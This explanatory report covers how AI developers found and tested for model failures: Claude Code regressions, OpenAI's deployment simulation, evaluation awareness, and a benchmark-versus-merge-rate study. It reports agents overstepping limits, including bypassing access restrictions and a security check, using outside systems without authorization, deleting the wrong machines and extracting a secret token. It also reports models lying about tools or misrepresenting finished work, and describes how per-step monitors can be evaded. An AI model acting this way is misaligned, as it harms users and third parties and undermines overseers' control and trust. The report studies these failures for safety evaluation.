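| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Slightly worse results, much less delay |
| Deletion of earlier reasoning in resumed sessions | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | No fault |
| Limit on the length of answers | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | No drop |

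Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how long the model thinks before it acts. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, the default in Claude Code was high, and some users complained that it thought for so long that it seemed frozen. Medium effort did slightly worse in Anthropic's tests but was much faster on most tasks, so Anthropic made it the default. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices showing how to raise the setting, but most users kept the default, and the company reversed the change on April 7.

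InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that the internal tests caught none of the three problems. That isn't quite right for the reasoning effort problem, because the tests did measure a loss. Anthropic judged the loss small enough to accept, and users disagreed. More trials would have measured it more precisely, but they would not have shown how much speed customers would give up to avoid it.

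The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so that at each step the model can see why it made its earlier edits. Anthropic also stores recently processed text in a cache, which makes the next request cheaper and faster, and clears it after a period of inactivity. For sessions idle for more than an hour, the engineers decided to drop the old reasoning once, since it was no longer in the cache. Instead, the program dropped it at every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. The agent kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had done things. Users saw it repeat itself, forget things and choose odd tools.

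This bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so tests that ran a task without a pause could not trigger it, no matter how many trials the team added. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce. One of them, which changed how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

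Anthropic called the idle session a corner case. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a note on the postmortem, the developer Willison (2026) reported that he had 11 such sessions open and had recently closed dozens more. He estimated that he spends more time in them than in new sessions. He is one heavy user, but his habits show that a state rare in testing can be common in someone's work.

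Because of the bug, each request differed from what the cache held, so the system had to process more text from scratch. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected. Ordinary engineering data, such as a count of cache misses in resumed sessions, might have revealed the bug without anyone grading answers.

The third change was an instruction in the system prompt, the text that the harness gives the model before the user's request. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic told it to use at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression in the evaluations Anthropic had chosen. Anthropic ran a broader set only during the later investigation, when it removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One of these evaluations showed a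 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

When a team runs many evaluations, one may show a drop by chance. That is less likely here because two models showed matching results, although Anthropic didn't name the evaluation or give its size. A drop this small is easy to miss. If 3% means three percentage points from a success rate of 80%, detecting it reliably takes about 2,800 trials of each version under the rule above. An evaluation of 100 tasks, run once per version, would reliably detect only a drop of about 16 points or more. Running both versions on the same tasks lowers both numbers.

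From March 26 to April 7, users could encounter two of the problems at once. From April 10 to 16, those with updated software encountered none. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but again found them hard to distinguish from normal variation. At first, neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. Many of the staff were using a different build of Claude Code from the public one.

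Some users had better evidence than the averages. InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had shifted from reading code first to editing it first. A person can measure this change in the agent's steps without knowing whether any of the tasks succeeded. The postmortem doesn't confirm all of Laurenzo's claims, but the symptoms fit the causes it gives. Anthropic said it was able to find the faults because users sent feedback or posted reproducible examples.

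Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact public build. Every change to the system prompt must go through a broad set of evaluations for each model and tests of what each line does. Changes that might reduce quality also get a waiting period and a gradual release. Anthropic also improved its automated code review. When it gave Opus 4.7 the faulty code and the other repositories needed to understand it, the model found the reasoning bug, which Opus 4.6 did not.

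### OpenAI's long-running model

In Anthropic's two cases, the agent got worse at what users wanted, whereas OpenAI's model pursued its tasks too persistently. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on July 20, 2026, describes a general-purpose model built to work on its own for very long periods. This model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. When OpenAI let a limited number of employees use it under monitoring, unwanted behavior appeared that the tests before deployment hadn't captured.

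Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they ran into a restriction, but OpenAI's long-running model often kept trying. In one case, it was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found an improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which asked for submissions on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. After about an hour, it got past the restrictions on outside access and posted there. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

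In another case, the model was supposed to solve a problem and noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions that weren't public. It tried to get them from the system that ran the evaluation. When a security check blocked the first attempt, it found a way around the check and wrote that it was doing so, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning.

OpenAI's controls mostly checked one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and sending sensitive ones to the user for approval. Over a run of hours or days, every step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. For example, the lamp shop's agent could refund a $225 table in five payments of $45, and a check on each refund would find nothing wrong because each is below the $50 limit for staff approval.

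OpenAI paused access to the model and made several changes before restoring it. It built tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember instructions better, after finding that its models were worse at this in long runs. It also gave users better ways to inspect a session. A new monitor reviews the whole run as it develops for signs that the model is getting around a limit set by the user or by a safety rule. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who lets the work continue if it was a false alarm.

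False alarms matter with a monitor like this because serious misbehavior is presumably rare. If one run in 1,000 contained it and the monitor wrongly stopped 1% of the others, there would be about ten false alarms for each real case, and users might start to dismiss the alarms without reading them. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less, but the company published no error rates.

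### From incidents to tests

According to OpenAI, a useful evaluation should resemble real use in the mix of runs and their length. A ten-step test can't show that a model loses track of an instruction after several hundred steps. OpenAI reports that improvements on the tests built from incidents coincided with safer behavior in actual use, but gives no figures.

It didn't publish the tests either, but the GitHub incident suggests what such a test would need. The starting state would contain the two conflicting instructions and an imitation of GitHub with no connection to the real site. The task would have to be long enough that the user's instruction is far back in the record by the time the results are ready. A program could then check whether the model had posted anything to the imitation site. The team would also want a second version in which the user allows posting there. Otherwise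 a model that never posts anything would pass, much like the do-nothing agent on τ-bench's airline tasks.

Some incidents lead to much simpler tests. For Claude Code's reasoning bug, a script could move the session's clock forward by more than an hour, send a few messages and count the blocks of reasoning in each request to the model. The blocks should accumulate again after the first deletion, but with the bug there is never more than one earlier block. The count doesn't depend on how well the model answers, so a few trials are enough, whereas comparing average success might take thousands. Developers could write this test only after someone had found the bug.

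OpenAI tested its new safeguards by replaying a small set of the internal environments in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI rated all those they missed as low-severity. In one of these, the model looked for a missing resource on other machines and tried, without good reason, to reach some belonging to other employees. In another, it issued a command to end every process it was allowed to end on a machine, but the command timed out before taking effect.

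The replay is weaker evidence than a repeated trial on τ-bench. OpenAI couldn't reconstruct the environments perfectly, and the model doesn't act the same way each time, so in some runs it may not have attempted the original action. Those runs can't show whether the monitor would have caught it. OpenAI also didn't report how many replays it ran, and even 20 without a serious miss would be compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 14%. Finally, the replay tested the safeguards on the incidents that had prompted them, which are easier to handle than new ones.

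OpenAI restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks before it published the report. This is encouraging, but it rests partly on the same monitor, which may have missed some cases. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior, and that tests have to be supplemented with a limited, monitored release that can be stopped. It has also tried to use recorded conversations to predict failures before release.

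### Tests that reached real systems

OpenAI's model made the GitHub post during an internal evaluation, which should not have affected anyone outside the company. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cited it. One of those came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which Prime Intellect was evaluating on the same contest. Opus 4.7 found the submission and used its idea, so the leak from OpenAI's test changed the result of Prime Intellect's.

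Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes more such cases, in which Claude models exploited a software flaw on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and worked around restrictions on access to data. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and considers the real-world impact minimal.

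The best-known case involves a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. According to the Associated Press story in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On July 18 it came to a page about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia and sent the police an invented tip. According to Anthropic's account in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out forms. The police system marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it. The department still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

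The model was working on the live web by design, whereas in four earlier incidents the testers believed the environment was closed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in an evaluation partner's security tests, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Claude models then gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some runs with internet access, and the fourth incident, from January 2026, came to light only in August.

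Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious. Anthropic had the transcripts all along but took months to learn what one of them contained.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately enabled internet access, which was then its standard practice in security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. The institute no longer enables access by default.

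An agent in an offline evaluation can cause harm outside the test if the environment isn't closed, and telling the model that it is in a simulation doesn't close it. The team has to check the network connection directly, before the first trial and again whenever the configuration changes. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. In the meantime, testing an agent that browses the web requires copies of websites, which respond only in the ways their builders anticipated.

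## OpenAI's Deployment Simulation: forecasting behaviour from recorded conversations

OpenAI built its tests for the long-running model after the incidents had happened. With Deployment Simulation, a method published in June 2026, it tries to forecast before release how often a new model will misbehave. OpenAI takes conversations with an earlier model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the reply. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method mainly on ChatGPT conversations, then extended it to coding agents, for which they also had to simulate tool results.

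### The five steps

OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent live traffic. For each one, it keeps the conversation up to and including that message, called the prefix, and discards the rest. Every eligible message has the same chance of selection, so the share of bad replies in the sample estimates the share in ordinary use. Prefixes chosen because an agent misbehaved next wouldn't give that estimate.

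Second, the candidate model (the one awaiting release) writes the next reply, in an environment as close to the live product as OpenAI can make it. It writes only one reply per prefix, although an agent's reply can include many tool calls. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

Third, an automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehavior that OpenAI does not yet track. Fourth, OpenAI adds any new kinds to its list, finalizes the grading instructions for each category and counts the failures. If the grader flags 25 of 100,000 replies, the forecast is 25 per 100,000. Fifth, after release, OpenAI applies the same graders to live conversations with the new model and compares the observed rates with the forecasts.

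### Forecasts for three releases

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. They removed identifying information and included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business customers, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and conversations with attached files, so the main results concern chat more than long agent runs.

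They tracked 20 categories. Some were disallowed content, such as hate speech. Others were misaligned actions, such as inventing the result of a tool call or claiming to have finished work. A GPT-5 model graded the last reply in each conversation. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies:

| Category | Previous model, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
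|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues compared how well the simulation and a set of deliberately difficult prompts predicted whether a problem would get better or worse. OpenAI had collected the prompts from conversations where earlier models misbehaved, and they cover nine of the disallowed-content categories. Over three releases, the observed rate in these categories changed at least 1.5-fold in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%).

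Three of the six misses by the difficult prompts concern extremist content. Every model had a failure rate of 0.0% on those prompts, so the prompts predicted no change each time. This is a weakness of fixed test sets, which can't register a change once every model passes. Without the extremism cases, the result is much less impressive, at 9 of 10 correct predictions against 7 of 10 for the difficult prompts.

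The forecasts also came fairly close to the actual rates. Across 60 combinations of category and release, the correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be either 15 or 6.7.

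Much of that correlation is easy to get, because GPT-5.4's rates ranged widely, from about 2 to 322 per 100,000, and the categories that are common with one model are mostly common with the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the rates that Williams and colleagues list give a correlation of about 0.88 with the forecasts and 0.87 with the previous model's rates.

In the formal test, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change (p = 0.66). Its forecasts were closer to the actual rates in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 that were more stable. Nobody knows before release which categories will change, so a team can't use the simulation only where it works best. The old rates would have been enough for a team that just wanted a low average error. But a team can never predict an increase by assuming that nothing will change,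 so it needs something like the simulation to find out what may get worse.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered predictions on March 6, 2026, before the model's release, but replaced them on April 20 after making the simulation more realistic. They first looked at the outcomes on April 21, so they couldn't fit the new forecasts to the results. However, OpenAI didn't yet have the new forecasts when it decided to release the model.

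Williams and colleagues later found and corrected two errors that had favored their method. One was a typo that gave the previous rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. The p-value for their method's advantage over the difficult prompts in estimating rates was 0.13 with the original forecasts, 0.006 with the replacement forecasts and 0.047 after the corrections. They don't treat the last figure as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

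### Where the errors came from

The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. It first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misalignment that Williams and colleagues knew of in ChatGPT traffic during this period. They established only after release that their audit of simulated replies would have found it beforehand. For GPT-5.4, they forecast that the rate would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

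A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the live product or because people's conversations have changed since OpenAI collected the prefixes. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own live traffic as well as from GPT-5.2's. The ratio of forecast to observed rate then splits into two factors:

$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{observed}} = \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}}_{\text{changed traffic}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{environment}}$$

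Here r(5.4 → 5.2) is the failure rate when GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic, and r(5.4) is its rate in live use. The factors can cancel. For example, the forecast looks perfect if the change in traffic halves the estimate and the environment doubles it.

With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. For calculator hacking, the environment must therefore account for at least an eightfold error. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between their sampling software and the live product's, which they have since fixed. The small remaining error is encouraging, because engineers can improve an environment but can't know what future users will type. But the finding covers successive models in one series, and a new tool could change what people ask for much more than the step from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4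 did.

In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI repeated the environment check with GPT-5.5 and again found a median error of 1.5-fold. It had since changed the simulation too much to fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5. OpenAI can only check forecasts if the measurement stays the same, so each improvement to the method can remove a chance to validate it.

### Simulating the results of tools

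When an agent's conversation is replayed, the candidate's tool calls still need responses. As with a shadow copy, live systems are unsuitable because they have changed since the original run and the test could cause the harm it is supposed to predict.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of evaluation awareness, avoids the problem by giving the model no tools, so it sees earlier tool calls in the conversation but can't make new ones. This may be enough to ask whether a conversation looks like a test, but it can't show what an agent would do over its next 50 steps.

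OpenAI has another language model write the tool results. Williams and colleagues tried this on roughly 120,000 Codex runs by OpenAI employees, with GPT-5.5 as the candidate and GPT-5.4 as both the original agent and the tool simulator. The simulator had four aids:

- The original run. If the candidate makes the same call as the old agent, the simulator can return the recorded result, including a temporary network failure.
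- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated environment. The simulator can run the candidate's commands there and report what they really do.
- A searchable database of tool calls and results from other conversations, which shows what each tool's output usually looks like.
- Read-only access to network services, so that it can look up what a request would probably have returned.

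To measure realism, OpenAI gave a judge based on GPT-5.4 the shared prefix and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A simulated tool result can be convincing but wrong. The simulator might let a request succeed that the real server would have refused, so the agent would never face the obstacle that leads to misbehavior. Comparing simulated and real rates of misbehavior is therefore more useful than checking whether tool results look convincing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding traffic, OpenAI found that the simulated rates roughly matched the real ones, within the margin of error.

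OpenAI now uses the method before releasing new models internally. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation predicted more serious misbehavior in coding than with GPT-5.5, and monitoring of employees' actual use showed an increase of similar size. In one case from that monitoring, a user authorized the deletion of three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it ran its cleanup on three others and may have destroyed unsaved work. The agreement between simulation and monitoring is good evidence for the method, although the forecast wasn't based only on an older model's traffic. Some of the prefixes came from employees' use of an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

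The next simulation predicted that GPT-6 Astra would seriously misbehave less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the two models on the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's for serious misbehavior, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one of GPT-6 Astra's flagged runs, a user had asked for help with duplicate notifications, and the model extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

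The gap is too large to be due to chance, but realism was lower than in the first study. GPT-5.6 Sol, the judge, mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time. The judge, the candidate and the tasks had all changed, so it's hard to say whether the simulator got worse or the judge got better.

### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

A model with evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognizes it is being tested, may behave better than it would in real use. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness with GPT-5.2 in live conversations, simulated conversations and six groups of traditional evaluations, including coding benchmarks, mathematics questions and tests for scheming.

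| Measure | Live traffic | Simulation | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate GPT-5.2 call classifies the run as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions a test of its alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| The model reasons about how it is graded or monitored | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The separate classifier seems to have relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Its near-perfect score on traditional evaluations shows that a model can easily recognize them when asked to, but not that GPT-5.2 thought about being tested during the task. Models may also notice a test without mentioning it in their reasoning.

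Models suspected a test slightly less in the simulated conversations than in the real ones. One explanation, from the discussion below a forum summary of the study (also called *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*), is that failing tools and unexpected file changes make models suspect a test even in real use, and that a simulation without tools has fewer such surprises.

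It is harder to keep coding agents from recognising a simulation. In the simulation of internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. The original runs came from several models, so differences between models may explain part of the gap. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed such awareness, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes it less likely that GPT-6 Astra looked better only because it noticed the test, but it doesn't rule out awareness that didn't appear in the model's reasoning.

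Other researchers use real sessions as the opening of a staged test. LURE, a 2026 study by Ivanov and Africa, replays real agent sessions and adds one request designed to test the model's alignment. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut 100 public coding sessions at a suitable point and steered each toward a situation that might tempt the agent to overstep. Another model continued each session for up to three exchanges, playing both the user and the tools. In one session, the agent has to upload code, its own credential fails, and a colleague's valid credential is in a nearby file.

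A judge comparing these continuations with other real sessions picked the continuation as the real one 42% of the time. The rate was 43% for the untouched source sessions and 29% for scenarios a model invented from scratch. In 900 continuations, no agent stated outright that it was in a test, and five seemed unsure whether they were.

Keeping a real opening therefore seems to preserve realism even when the rest is staged. But LURE and Lim and Neo's continuations can't forecast how often a failure will occur in live use, because the researchers choose the situation. Depending on the model, the agent used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions. Estimating a rate for live traffic from that result would require knowing how often agents encounter both a rejected credential and a colleague's working one.

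### Failures too rare to sample

Deployment Simulation has the opposite limitation: it can estimate how often common failures occur but is likely to miss rare ones. If a failure has probability p in each run, the chance that N independent runs all avoid it is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound after N clean runs is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

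OpenAI's monitor assigns a higher severity level to actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan, and it flagged no such actions in GPT-6 Astra's 54,218 simulated tasks. By the rule of three, which gives a 95% upper bound of 3/N when N trials produce no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 18,000. This bound assumes that the monitor detects every case. If it detects only half, the bound doubles to 6/N, or about one in 9,000.

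A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. It would take 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Yet a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce ten such failures daily. OpenAI doesn't expect the method, as used in its experiments, to measure behavior rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

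Discovering an unknown kind of failure takes even more data, because a single odd reply may not be recognizable as part of a pattern. When Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 live GPT-5.4 conversations after release, they assumed they would notice any new kind of failure that appeared at least ten times. On that assumption, they could reliably detect only kinds with a rate above 2.9 per 100,000, nearly seven times the 3/N bound. They found no new kinds above that rate.

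Staged stress tests can catch rare failures because they create the dangerous situation on purpose. Suppose the situation with the colleague's credential arises in one in 50,000 live sessions, and the agent misuses the credential 4% of the time when it does. The failure then occurs once in 1.25 million sessions. A simulation of 100,000 random sessions has about an 8% chance of including at least one such failure, while 100 staged sessions have a 98% chance.

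Staging also lets testers try situations missing from earlier traffic, such as using a tool the old model didn't have. For GPT-6 Astra, the UK AI Security Institute simulated hard security challenges in which internet access appeared to be switched on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, the model attacked targets outside the challenge, for example by trying to slip malicious code into public software. When the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. All the targets were simulated. A developer who looked only at ordinary coding traffic would probably not have seen this behaviour.

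Evaluation awareness is again a problem in these tests. GPT-6 Astra often considered that the institute's environment might be fake, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this influenced the model's actions. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one high effort setting and 51% at the highest. Partly for this reason, Apollo considers the low rates of misbehavior in its tests weak evidence about the model's alignment.

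As a compromise, Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions sample risky conversations more heavily and correct for this when calculating the overall rate. If one conversation in 1,000 involves credentials, a team could draw half its sample from that group, then weight that group's failure rate by one in 1,000 in the final estimate. This only helps with risks that the team knows how to look for and that already occur in the old traffic.

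### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers don't have access to OpenAI's traffic, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had chatted with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free and agreed to have their chats published. Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 of the conversations, had five newer OpenAI models write the last reply, and compared the failure rates with those in live traffic.

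The correlation was 0.65, which is better than one might expect from data this old and conversations this short. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. Williams and colleagues compared WildChat with recent private data on three of the models and found an average error of 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with the private data. Predictions from WildChat also identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

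Researchers outside OpenAI also lack the models' full reasoning, which the grader normally uses to judge misalignment. When Sheahan and Carroll withheld it from the grader, the average error in the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The increase was much larger for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to detect without seeing how sure the model was.

Forecasts from WildChat were much less accurate for the six categories of failure that Sheahan and Carroll considered especially relevant to agent tasks, including lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work. Errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. WildChat's short chats from 2023 contain few situations in which an agent could fail in these ways. Public coding sessions like those Lim and Neo used are closer to current use, but only a company with private traffic can check how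 accurate forecasts from them are.

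## The suspension of Claude Fable 5: benchmark scores and merged code

OpenAI's simulation forecasts how often a new model will misbehave. Developers choosing a coding model also want to know whether it will get more work done, and they mostly have to judge that from benchmark scores. In June 2026 Anthropic had to withdraw its newest coding model for 19 days, which made it possible to test whether a model with a higher score does get more work done.

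Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. On June 12 the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it suspended the model for everyone until July 1. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that its other models stayed available. Most affected developers turned to Claude Opus 4.8. The benchmark SWE-Bench Pro counts a programming task as solved if the new code passes the tests from the original fix. Opus 4.8 had scored 69.2% on it, and Fable 5 had scored 80.0%.

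*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) tracked these developers' pull requests on GitHub. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it adds the change.

### Why the suspension is a natural experiment

Comparing the users of two models can be misleading. When Hua pooled pull requests from seven Wednesdays in July and August, developers had merged 91.7% of those that named Opus 4.8, the weaker model, and 89.2% of those that named Fable 5. For the same developer working on the same project, the gap shrank to 0.9 points, which could easily be chance. Much of the original gap came from which developers had chosen each model and how readily their projects merge code.

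A randomized experiment avoids this problem by assigning the models at random. In a natural experiment, an outside event changes what people have access to, for reasons unrelated to their work. Here the developers didn't choose when to stop using Fable 5. Any other cause of the result would have to affect only Fable 5's users, begin around June 12 and end around July 1.

Still, a plain before-and-after comparison isn't enough, because other things change in the same weeks. Holidays, for example, slow down merging for everyone. Difference-in-differences deals with this by measuring the change among affected people and subtracting the change among unaffected people over the same period. With invented numbers:

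| Share of pull requests merged | With the strong model | After losing it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected developers | 90% | 84% | −6 points |
| Other developers | 88% | 85% | −3 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | −3 points |

The affected developers' rate fell by six points, but it would probably have fallen by three anyway, so losing the model accounts for the other three. This estimate holds even though the two groups started at different levels, provided they would have moved in parallel without the suspension. Nobody can observe that directly, but a researcher can check whether the groups moved together at times when neither had the strong model.

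### Design and results

The affected group consisted of 297 developers who had opened at least one pull request naming Fable 5 during its first three days. The control group had 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never named Fable 5. Hua recorded whether each pull request was merged within seven days and fitted this model:

$$m_{jd} = a_j + g_d + u\,B_{jd} + v\,F_{jd} + w\,R_{jd} + e_{jd}$$

For a pull request that developer j opened on day d, m is 1 if it was merged in time and 0 otherwise. a accounts for stable differences between developers, g accounts for whatever affected everyone on a given day, and e is the remaining variation. B, F and R mark the affected group's pull requests before the release, during the first three days of access, and after access returned. The suspension is the baseline, so (v + w)/2 is the average effect of having Fable 5.

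That effect was +1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3. The placebo u, which compares two periods without Fable 5, should be near zero if the groups moved in parallel. It was −2.6 points (−6.2 to +1.1), which is compatible with zero but larger in magnitude than the effect Hua was trying to measure, so the method can't detect differences of a point or two here.

The interval is also consistent with a substantial benefit. During the suspension, about 8% of the affected developers' pull requests failed to merge within a week. With a gain of 4.3 percentage points, roughly half of those would have merged in time.

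Access to Fable 5 was also a weaker treatment than it sounds. The model appeared in 82% of the group's pull requests in the first three days but in 27% after the suspension. Subscribers could spend at most half their weekly allowance on it until July 7, and RANE's *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026) reports that the restored version would hand some routine coding and debugging to Opus 4.8. Hua adjusted for the share of pull requests that named Fable 5 and estimated an effect of +2.7 points per pull request that used it (−2.6 to +8.0).

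Only one of Hua's alternative calculations gave a statistically significant gain, of 3.6 points (+0.1 to +7.1). That calculation included every pull request by these developers, whether or not it named a model, and gave each developer equal weight. In that sample, only 14% of pull requests before the suspension named Fable 5, and 2% of those after it. The model could hardly have raised the overall rate by 3.6 points unless developers used it far more than they recorded.

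Hua also looked at ordinary upgrades, comparing 1,208 developers in the week before a new Claude model came out and the week after they switched to it.

| Upgrade | Gain on SWE-Bench Pro | Change in merge rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | 10.9 | −4.1 (−9.7 to +1.6) |
| Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | 4.9 | −0.1 (−1.9 to +1.6) |
| Opus 4.8 to 5 | 10.0 | −0.8 (−2.3 to +0.7) |
| Opus 5 to 5.5 | 10.7 | −1.7 (−5.9 to +2.6) |
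| Sonnet 5 to 5.5 | 18.1 | −3.5 (−7.8 to +0.9) |
| All five combined | | −0.9 (−1.9 to +0.2) |

The combined estimate is much more precise than the one from the suspension, but the developers chose when to switch. The largest drop could also have come from Anthropic's short-lived limit on the length of Claude Code's answers, which was introduced on April 16, the day Opus 4.7 came out. Subtracting the change among developers who didn't switch gave −1.1 points (−3.1 to +0.9).

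Three explanations fit these results. The benchmark gain may not carry over to everyday work, or it may carry over in ways the merge rate doesn't measure. Developers may also have given the stronger models harder work, which would keep the merge rate level even if the models were better at every kind of task.

### What the merge rate could show

In the week before an upgrade, the developers who later switched already got 94.5% of their pull requests merged within seven days. 84% of them had every pull request merged, so a better model could not raise their merge rate.

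A merge is also little evidence of what anyone else thought of the code. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests from the suspension study, 95% of those merged were merged by their own authors, and 90% of the full sample had no approval from another account. The median time from opening to merging was under half an hour. The merge rate therefore mostly measures whether a developer considered the work finished.

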